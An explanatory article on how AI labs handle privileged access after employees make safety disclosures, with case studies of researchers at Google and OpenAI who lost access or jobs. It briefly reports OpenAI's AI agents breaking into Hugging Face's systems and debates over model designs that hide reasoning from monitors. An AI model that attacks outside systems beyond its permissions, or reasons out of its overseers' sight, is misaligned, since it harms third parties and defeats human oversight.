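# Restricting staff access after internal safety disclosures at AI labs

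## Privileged access and safety disclosures at AI labs

Companies that develop frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) give a minority of their employees access to the files that make up a model, the machines that train it, and the records of what has gone wrong with it. Occasionally, one of these employees reports a danger or reports that the company is breaking a safety promise. The company then has to decide whether and how to change that person's access.

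Suppose a researcher has access to the weights of her company's newest model and to the log of its safety incidents. She writes to the board that managers are breaking a published safety commitment, and she cites entries in the log. The security team then considers suspending her account. One team member points out that she can copy the weights, the company's most valuable file. Someone in the legal department replies that she had the same access last week and no one objected. Suspending her account might protect the model from theft, or it might punish her for telling the board something it needed to know. Either way, she would lose access to the log entries that support her complaint.

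Privileged access is permission to reach systems or information closed to most staff, such as model weights, training clusters, unreleased models or incident logs. A safety disclosure is a worker's report of a danger or safety failing, made inside the company or to an authority, an outside assessor or the public. The discloser is the person who makes the report, whether or not any law protects her. An access restriction is any reduction of a person's access, from closer logging or the loss of one permission to a full account lock. Security professionals use "insider threat" to mean the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, intentionally or carelessly.

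### What privileged access covers

The clearest public lists of privileged resources at AI labs come from the terms on which developers give outsiders access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use: model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. The table adds the other kinds of access that matter when a company considers restricting a staff member's access.

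| Access | Harm it permits | Use in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Copying the model, so that others can run it without the developer's safeguards | Testing the model directly, also with safeguards off |
| Training code and architecture designs | Giving a competitor the methods; planting a flaw | Checking what training rewards, and whether a design hides the model's reasoning |
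| Unreleased models | Misusing abilities that have no safeguards yet; revealing plans | Finding dangers before release |
| Training clusters | Diverting computing power; corrupting or halting a training run | Watching how behaviour changes during training |
| Incident logs | Leaking weaknesses that an attacker could reuse; altering or deleting evidence | Reconstructing what a model did and who knew |
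| Internal chat | Gathering secrets from many teams at once | Learning what colleagues have noticed |
| Other people's mailboxes | Reading legal advice, personnel matters and board papers | Little or none |
| Buildings | Planting listening devices; taking hardware | Meeting colleagues; using machines kept off the network |

A company can undo some of these harms much more easily than others. It can rebuild a corrupted training run from an earlier checkpoint, at a cost, but it cannot take back a leaked copy of the weights. Locking an employee's account also does not protect an architecture design she has already read, because she can remember its main idea.

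CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave six METR employees hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it withheld the architecture details because it fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes warrant it.

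Incident logs have become more sensitive during 2026 because they are now potential evidence. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the company's best-known incident among 80 that showed a "loss of control". Someone who can read such logs can embarrass the company, and may also be one of the few people able to tell whether its public account is accurate.

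Access to buildings and mailboxes gets less attention than access to model weights. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a Saudi national over the alleged bugging of sensitive meeting-room discussions at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, said that nearly a year earlier she had asked the company to remove her access to an executive's email and that it had not done so, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. By her account, she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company had no problem with her having the access. Such permissions don't help anyone's safety work, and they accumulate when nobody is responsible for removing them.

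### Why safety staff hold so much of it

Researchers looking for failures cannot know in advance where they will find them. Anthropic makes this point about outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it says it wants to close the gap between their understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the access this requires, which covers the models, how the company trained them and how their safeguards work. In-house safety staff need at least as much access, usually for longer.

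A description of how a safeguard fails also serves as instructions for getting past it. Anthropic gives this and commercial sensitivity as the two reasons it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. The people best placed to find a weakness are therefore among those who could do the most damage with it. Their ordinary working habits probably make the problem worse because, in an access log, they look much like those of someone preparing to leak. Somebody investigating an incident opens records from many teams, copies transcripts in bulk and discusses them with outside specialists.

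In the most serious incident of summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. OpenAI's researchers worked out what had happened partly by reading the agents' written reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examine internal records of the attack. According to Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who served on the collaboration team, objected internally that METR would not get enough access. Neither position is unreasonable, since the same logs could contain both the explanation of the attack and details of the model's design.

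A developer can ease the conflict by dividing access. According to Clubic, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. At OpenAI, Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, receives only selected models, relevant training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions in training. However, narrow access can leave investigators unaware of what they are missing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal chat. In her view, conversations with employees reveal an investigator's blind spots. A company that divides its own safety team's access too finely will have the same problem.

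Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. It is weaker still for an employee, because a bank examiner answers to the regulator, while the researcher in the example is reporting the company that pays her salary and controls her access to the evidence.

### Who receives a safety disclosure

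The recipient matters to the access decision because it largely settles whether confidential information has left the company.

Employees usually take a concern to a manager first. The manager normally has access to most of the relevant information and may be able to fix the problem the same day, but may also be responsible for it. An internal hotline bypasses the manager and can offer anonymity, though that protection can be weak at an AI lab. If five people have opened a particular incident file, a complaint that quotes it has five possible sources. The board has authority over management and is entitled to the company's confidential information, so a report to the board, like one to a manager or a hotline, keeps that information inside the company.

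Regulators are outside the company, but they can demand documents and impose consequences. Whistleblower statutes protect many reports to authorities, on conditions that vary by jurisdiction. The press lacks a regulator's powers and has no duty to keep the developer's secrets. It can reach a wide audience, and nobody can withdraw information once it is published.

AI company employees seeking freedom to disclose risks first set out their demands collectively in June 2024, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and colleagues. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind; six of the thirteen withheld their names. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that, without effective government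 oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements silence them and ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish critics through their vested financial benefits. They also asked for a verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and for a culture in which staff may raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets. Their most contested demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, though they accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel once one exists. The retaliation they named was financial. William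 Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI, told TIME that giving an interview might cost him equity worth millions of dollars. The letter does not mention access to systems.

Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on trust, and that colleagues have to know that safety staff will keep their confidences. The objection has some merit, because much of what a safety researcher learns comes from engineers on other teams who choose to tell her, and they may stop if they expect to read about it later. But it applies much more to public disclosure than to a report to the board, and as TIME noted, it partly depends on the company's leaders behaving responsibly.

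The letter asked for an "independent organization", and since it appeared, third-party assessors have begun to fill that role. These are outside bodies that a developer lets examine its models, records or safety practices. Companies differ sharply in what they let employees tell an assessor. At Anthropic, staff may speak to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend), except about the withheld categories. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms apply only to the top level of a three-level scheme. Assessors at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, so a concern that an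 employee brings to them may never be published.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's own conditions, which also bar it from publishing information based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet.

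An employee worried about OpenAI's training methods therefore cannot raise her concern with Apollo in confidence unless she is already on the approved list. The same conversation might be ordinary work at one company and a breach of policy at another, under a contract she may never have read. Korbak, who lost his job at OpenAI along with Wang, has called for clear company rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would probably harm no one.

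### From closer logging to a locked account

A company that decides to restrict access has more choices than leaving everything as it was or locking the account. Roughly from mildest to most severe, it can:

- log the person's activity more closely, while she keeps every permission;
- block downloads and exports, so that she can read files but not copy them;
- require a second employee to approve or attend certain actions, such as opening the weights;
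- withdraw one permission and leave the others;
- remove her from every system connected with a particular model or project;
- suspend all privileged access, while she keeps ordinary email and her desk;
- lock the whole account and take back her laptop and building pass.

The order is approximate because severity depends on the job. A researcher who studies the internal workings of models can do almost nothing without the weights, so losing access to them may be worse for her than a month of intrusive monitoring, while a policy analyst might not notice the loss. Severity also depends on how long a restriction lasts and how visible it is. Colleagues will see an account disappear from a shared channel, but they will probably never learn about extra logging. The choice among these measures depends on the evidence of a security risk and on how long the company needs to examine it.

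An access restriction, as the term is used here, leaves the person employed, and the company can reverse it. Other decisions can look the same to the employee. Paid leave stops her work, and companies often combine it with an account lock, but either can happen without the other. Dismissal ends her employment, and she loses access as a result. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak recalls that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

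Routine removal of unneeded access is harder to tell apart from retaliation. Under good security practice, people have only the permissions their current work requires and lose the rest when they change projects. If a company does this on a schedule and applies the same criteria to everyone, the removals are unrelated to any disclosure. But if it lets old permissions accumulate for a year and then removes one researcher's in the week after she writes to the board, it will struggle to show that the removal was routine.

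## Cases in which AI researchers lost access or their jobs after raising concerns

Between December 2020 and October 2026, at least seven AI researchers at Google and OpenAI lost access or their jobs after raising concerns about the company's models, security or conduct. Google said one had resigned. For the other six, the companies cited their rules on confidential or sensitive information. All seven disputed the company's account. No court or regulator is known to have decided who was right, so the record consists mainly of the two sides' own accounts.

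### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, Google

Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's AI ethics research team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It covered the models' energy use, the prejudices they learn from their training text, and how easily their fluent output misleads people. In November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with a list of conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company could not meet them. She also criticised the handling of the paper and Google's record on diversity in an email to an internal mailing list for women in the research division and their allies.

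About a day later, on 2 December 2020, a manager wrote to Gebru that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and the company closed her account. The manager said Google was acting immediately because parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what it expects of a manager. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that Gebru had submitted it too late for proper review. Gebru replied that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

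Her concerns were largely about bias and the treatment of staff, so they count as a safety disclosure only under a broad definition. The case is unusual because a manager wrote that something she had told colleagues was a reason to end her employment sooner. It never became clear how much the paper itself contributed to the decision. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised a review. Google completed it in February 2021 and changed some of its procedures, but did not publish the findings.

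Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and began to collect evidence about it. Axios reported in January 2021 that she had used automated scripts to search her own messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru, and that Google had locked her account. Google said its security systems automatically lock an account when someone may have compromised its credentials or when activity triggers an automated rule on handling sensitive data. It said the systems had detected that the account had copied thousands of files out of the company and shared them with several external accounts, and that it had told Mitchell this.

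Mitchell was locked out for about a month before Google dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Google never publicly showed what the files contained or who controlled the external accounts.

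Mitchell's case comes closest of these to an access restriction on its own, because she was still employed during the month her account was locked. The automated rule is also the best argument any of the companies has offered that it acted for a reason unconnected with the disclosure. If software locked the account because of the number of files, it would presumably have done the same to someone who had never criticised Google. But that explains only the first day, after which people who knew who she was decided to keep the account locked and, later, to dismiss her. The rule also doesn't explain why she copied the files. How far a company may hold such copying against a discloser is a separate question about security evidence.

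### Blake Lemoine, Google

Lemoine, an engineer, was testing Google's conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful speech when he came to believe that it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this. Google's specialists reviewed it and told him the evidence did not support his claim. He then looked for a lawyer to represent the model and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. He also said he had given a US senator's office documents that he believed showed religious discrimination.

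Google put its engineer Blake Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June 2022 for breaching its confidentiality policy. He lost access to his Google account the same day, according to a Washington Post story published on 11 June. In July Google dismissed him, calling his claims about its language model LaMDA unfounded and saying that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies. Lemoine had predicted his dismissal when the leave began, writing that Google often used such leave as a step towards firing someone. He published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA and said he was only sharing a discussion he had had with a co-worker.

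Very few researchers agreed with Blake Lemoine that Google's LaMDA was sentient, and that has tended to draw attention away from the sequence of events. His leave began about two months after he shared a document with Google executives and, by his account, one day after he gave documents to a senator's office. Google said that he had broken confidentiality but did not say publicly which of his several contacts had done so. The distinction could have mattered a good deal, because a conversation with a congressional office may have legal protection that a conversation with a newspaper lacks.

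### Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. By his own account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or research secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with a couple of board members. He said HR then gave him a formal warning for sharing it.

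OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 along with Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on superalignment. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that, after an internal investigation, the company accused both of leaking, and that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Izmailov is not known to have made a safety disclosure. There is also no public sign that OpenAI restricted Aschenbrenner's access in the months between the memo and his dismissal.

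Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that the supposed leak was a document about the safety and security measures that advanced AI would need. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him outright that he would have received a warning instead of being fired if not for the security memo. Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarised the interview in *OpenAI #8*, lists as another possible grievance Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of the staff signed. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure.

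If Aschenbrenner's account of what OpenAI told him is accurate, the memo almost certainly played a part in his dismissal. But the account rests on his recollection of a private meeting, and Mowshowitz warned readers that they were hearing only one side. Later reporting supports what the memo said about security. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (2026), five people familiar with the company say staff had been taking such warnings to its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They also say that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security. This reporting doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, and it arguably makes his case seem less unusual, since other people gave similar warnings and not all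 of them lost their jobs.

### Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI

Balesni, Korbak and Wang, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026, had spent the summer arguing, inside the company and in public, that people would soon lose the ability to see how AI models reason. Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers check this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve it, and Wang was a co-author. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, staff at several companies were by that summer discussing designs that would reason for longer while writing down less.

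Balesni pursued the matter furthest inside OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal that companies agree not to make this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August he and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

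Korbak's contact with outsiders was part of his job. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs for that investigation, and the two men wrote to each other on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up. KJZZ reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for pacing.

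All three researchers had spoken openly about their concerns before OpenAI dismissed them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects some of their posts from that time. Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

#### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki publicly called the reporting confused, though he said he too was worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Eight days later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight of its agents. Recurrence means, roughly, that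 a model feeds its intermediate results back through itself, so it can reason further without producing text. The leaked design was therefore both a highly valuable commercial secret and a safety matter.

OpenAI was already tightening its security. The Indian Express reported in November that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Within weeks of the Astra story, an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation into the leak, and the company's security investigators called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the Signal chats between the two of them. Some of the chats on the phones were set to delete messages automatically.

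About a week later, OpenAI called each of the three to a separate meeting at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them, which ended their access. The Journal did not report whether OpenAI had reduced their access in the week between the phone inspection and the dismissals, which would be the best evidence of how seriously it took the risk of further leaks. If OpenAI left the three suspected leakers with all their permissions that week, it probably did not think they were about to leak more, whereas if it quietly cut their access, it was treating the danger as real before it had decided to dismiss them.

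#### What OpenAI told them, and what it told the public

The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, and only orally. Korbak told the Journal that the company said he had broken trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. In the post that The Indian Express reproduces, he identifies the third party as METR and says nobody told him what he had said or done, or when. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email.

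Wang says she had already asked OpenAI to remove this access, without success. By her account in the Financial Express, the company had given it to her for recruiting, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own. After opening the sensitive message, she asked the IT department again to remove the access. OpenAI did not object to the access itself, so its complaint was presumably about how she used it, but it has not said so publicly.

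OpenAI's public explanation expanded somewhat over October but did not become more specific. The company first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of this information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. On 9 October, the company's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They added that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason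 for the firings. By mid-October, it was describing a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* (2026).

The researchers responded on 8 October in an open letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being The Information's source. They also wrote that they did not believe their contacts with outsiders had exceeded their mandate, and that board members and top executives had known about those contacts. They wrote that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up its policies as it went along. Greenblatt also denied passing confidential information to reporters. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

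In their letter, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking to the rest of the field. The letter also included Korbak's call for clear rules on contact with outsiders. The passages quoted in the press do not include a request for their jobs back. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

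#### Leak inquiry or pretext

Balesni said in a post that he believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety before the company's short-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Many outsiders agreed. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought the reasons given were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time.

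The Journal's report weakens that inference somewhat. A leak inquiry would explain why OpenAI questioned the three at around the same time and dismissed them together. It would also explain why the reasons differ, since investigators who search three people's phones and accounts for one leak may well find three unrelated breaches. On this reading, OpenAI failed to prove the leak and dismissed them for the other breaches it found. This is equally consistent with OpenAI honestly suspecting them and with it welcoming a reason to dismiss them. The choice of whom to investigate could also have depended on who had been complaining.

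Disappearing messages make the matter harder to resolve, because once they are gone neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is a fair point for someone whose chats may attract hackers. But a leak investigator could reasonably worry about them, particularly in chats with the suspected recipient on an app the company has not approved.

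Comparison with other employees would help show whether OpenAI retaliated, more than further statements from either side would. OpenAI questioned other people in the same inquiry. The case for retaliation would be much stronger if some of them also used disappearing messages with outsiders, had no record of criticising the company and kept their jobs. It would be weak if OpenAI dismissed people with no such record for the same conduct. Courts use such comparisons in retaliation cases, but OpenAI has not published the information needed to make one here.

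Even Balesni has allowed for a more innocent explanation, writing in mid-October that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

OpenAI may have reasons for its silence. Employment matters are private, and describing a leak in detail can repeat it. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI also remembers Aschenbrenner, who says the company told him exactly which action it fired him for, and whose account made OpenAI look worse. But staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which of their own habits are safe. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is a chilling effect, in which staff stay silent because they have seen what happened to someone who disclosed, although so far the evidence for it comes from the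 people OpenAI dismissed.

#### After the dismissals

Nobody outside OpenAI has established what information the three mishandled, who received it, or whether any of it was secret. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, declined to judge the dismissals because he lacked these facts, but he doubted that the law protects disclosures to private safety organisations. That doubt does not apply to Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive, which took place inside the company. It is not clear whether any of the three has gone to court or complained to an agency.

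*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained eleven sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November for answers. As members of the minority party, they had no power to compel a reply.

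The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to a previous letter from Casar on 31 August. Neither employee is reported to have lost access or a job. This counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, though less than it would if the executives had acted on the warnings.

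The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to drop METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

### How the cases compare

The intervals in the table depend on which disclosure starts the count. Most of these people had been raising concerns with several recipients for months, and an employer can nearly always point to an earlier complaint it tolerated.

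| Case | Interval between disclosure and loss of access | Written reasons | Review of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | About a day after her message to colleagues | Yes, in a manager's email | Google's own, findings unpublished |
| Mitchell, 2021 | About seven weeks after the dismissal she criticised | Google says it explained the lock to her; unclear whether in writing | No independent review known |
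| Lemoine, 2022 | About two months after his document to executives; one day after he gave papers to a senator's office, by his account | Unclear | No independent review known |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Several months after his memo reached board members | Unclear; he describes an oral explanation | OpenAI's internal investigation; no independent review known |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | One to two months after Balesni's August proposal | No, by their account | OpenAI's internal investigation; questions from House Democrats |

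In all these cases, the loss of access came with a dismissal, an inquiry or a period of leave, and usually more than one of these. There is therefore little evidence about suspending access alone. The closest case is Mitchell's month under an account lock, but Google was investigating her throughout.

The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative. A researcher who has lost her job has a story that newspapers want, and she has less reason to keep quiet than one who has lost a single permission for two weeks and still has a salary and a manager to think about. Companies may have imposed many limited restrictions after disclosures, fairly or unfairly, that outsiders haven't heard of. So these seven people's experience is weak evidence of whether a short, narrow restriction with written reasons would protect a company's secrets or frighten its staff as much as a dismissal does.

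## Whether a disclosure can itself justify restricting access

Suppose the researcher who wrote to her board about the incident log has done nothing unusual with her account. Her company still has to decide whether the letter alone justifies changing her access. It could restrict her access as a precaution, adopt a standstill by promising to leave a discloser's access unchanged for a fixed period, or disregard the letter and treat her like any colleague who had used the same systems in the same way.

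### Restriction as a precaution

The argument for precaution is that wrongly suspending access does less harm than wrongly leaving it in place. An honest researcher suspended for a fortnight loses two weeks' work and some goodwill, and the company can then restore her access. If a thief keeps access and steals the weights, the company cannot get them back. A company might therefore reasonably suspend access on a suspicion much too weak to justify dismissal.

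Someone who has accused her managers may also be about to leave, and a person who is leaving has more reason to take files and less to lose if she is caught. Security specialists treat conflict at work as a warning sign. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, a report from the CERT security division at Carnegie Mellon University, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) note that earlier research had found conflict with co-workers among the precursors of serious insider incidents. They also studied three cases in which disgruntled insiders did deliberate harm, and found that the insiders' attachment to their job, organisation and colleagues tended to weaken over time.

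A disclosure can also damage trust. After OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, its research leaders wrote that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust", in a statement that the Financial Express reproduced. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI told him that it had lost trust in him because of his outside contacts. A company that shows its designs to hundreds of people cannot watch all of them closely, so it depends on their discretion. A manager who no longer trusts an employee's discretion has some reason to limit what that employee sees.

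Managers who say they trust an employee may mean that she will keep secrets, or that she won't make trouble for them. A letter to the board gives no reason to doubt that she will keep secrets, because the board is entitled to the information. If her managers trust her less after reading it, they are probably reacting to the trouble. A conversation with an outside organisation is harder to classify, particularly where the company's rules on such contact are unclear.

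The argument from conflict has a different weakness, which is that it also applies to employees who fall out with their managers over pay, miss promotions or interview with competitors. Any of them may be about to leave, some for a firm that would want the weights. If the company restricts all these people on the same terms, the disclosure is irrelevant to the policy. If it restricts only those who made disclosures, it can't credibly say that it is worried about people leaving. Someone planning to steal the weights also has a reason not to write to the board, since the letter would draw attention to her account. How much a disclosure raises the probability of theft depends on how rare theft is among all staff.

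The comparison of two mistakes also leaves out most of the harm of suspending an honest researcher. If her complaint is correct, the danger she describes may still be growing, and the company has removed the person who knows which log entries to read. The investigators who replace her may take weeks to learn what she knows, or may accept the explanation of the managers she accused. Wiblin argues that events in AI now move too fast to wait for governments, so staff who object loudly are among the few people able to hold a company to account in time. A safety team is of little use if its members keep quiet about what they find, whether or not his view of the companies is right.

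#### Whether restriction can add to the risk

A precaution can also make an employee angrier. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* describes disgruntlement as a common motive for sabotage, theft and espionage, and recommends that employers reduce it by treating staff fairly and supporting them. Moore and colleagues say that relying too heavily on constraint and monitoring can alienate staff and worsen the threat.

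Their evidence for this is suggestive at best. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) reports that Moore and colleagues surveyed insider-threat specialists and received usable answers from 23 of about 90 organisations. Each specialist estimated, on five-point scales, how well supported employees felt and how often they committed digital theft or sabotage. Where perceived support was one point higher, misconduct was rated 1.04 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.41 to 2.71 points. Where perceived fairness was one point higher, misconduct was rated 0.35 points lower, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.78.

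The same person supplied both numbers for each organisation, so the correlation could come entirely from some specialists' low opinions of their employers. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. They recruited through an existing network and say that nobody should generalise from the result. Their computer simulation, in which greater satisfaction halves the number of incidents over twenty years, adds little evidence because they had to assume what share of disgruntled employees attack.

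None of this research tested what happens when a company restricts a discloser's access, but it does give companies reason to doubt that restriction is the safe choice whenever they are unsure. A researcher who has lost access to the logs but still has her laptop and her memory, and now also has a grievance, may be more dangerous than she was before.

### What an employer owes a discloser

Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, a textbook summary of the ethical debate, notes that some scholars worry whistleblowing is disloyal by definition. If they were right, a company might owe a discloser very little. The main theories of whistleblowing contradict this view for different reasons, and each has implications for access that its authors did not spell out.

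Richard De George justifies whistleblowing by the harm it can prevent. He argues that an employee may go public if the company's product or policy will seriously harm the public, she has told her immediate superior, and she has then exhausted the internal channels, going as far as the board if necessary. Going public becomes a duty if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that doing so will bring about the necessary change and is worth the personal risk.

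De George's conditions for going to the press favour the employer, because they require an employee to raise the problem inside the company first. But the company only benefits from this requirement if its internal channels work. If it suspends her for writing to the board, she has exhausted those channels and learned that using them is useless, which brings her closer to meeting the conditions.

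The requirement for documents also creates a practical problem. A conscientious employee will want to copy the log entries before anyone can alter them, and security software is built to detect that kind of copying. Her concern doesn't entitle her to take whatever she likes. But she would have far less reason to make her own copies if the company promised to preserve the records she cites and gave the board a copy.

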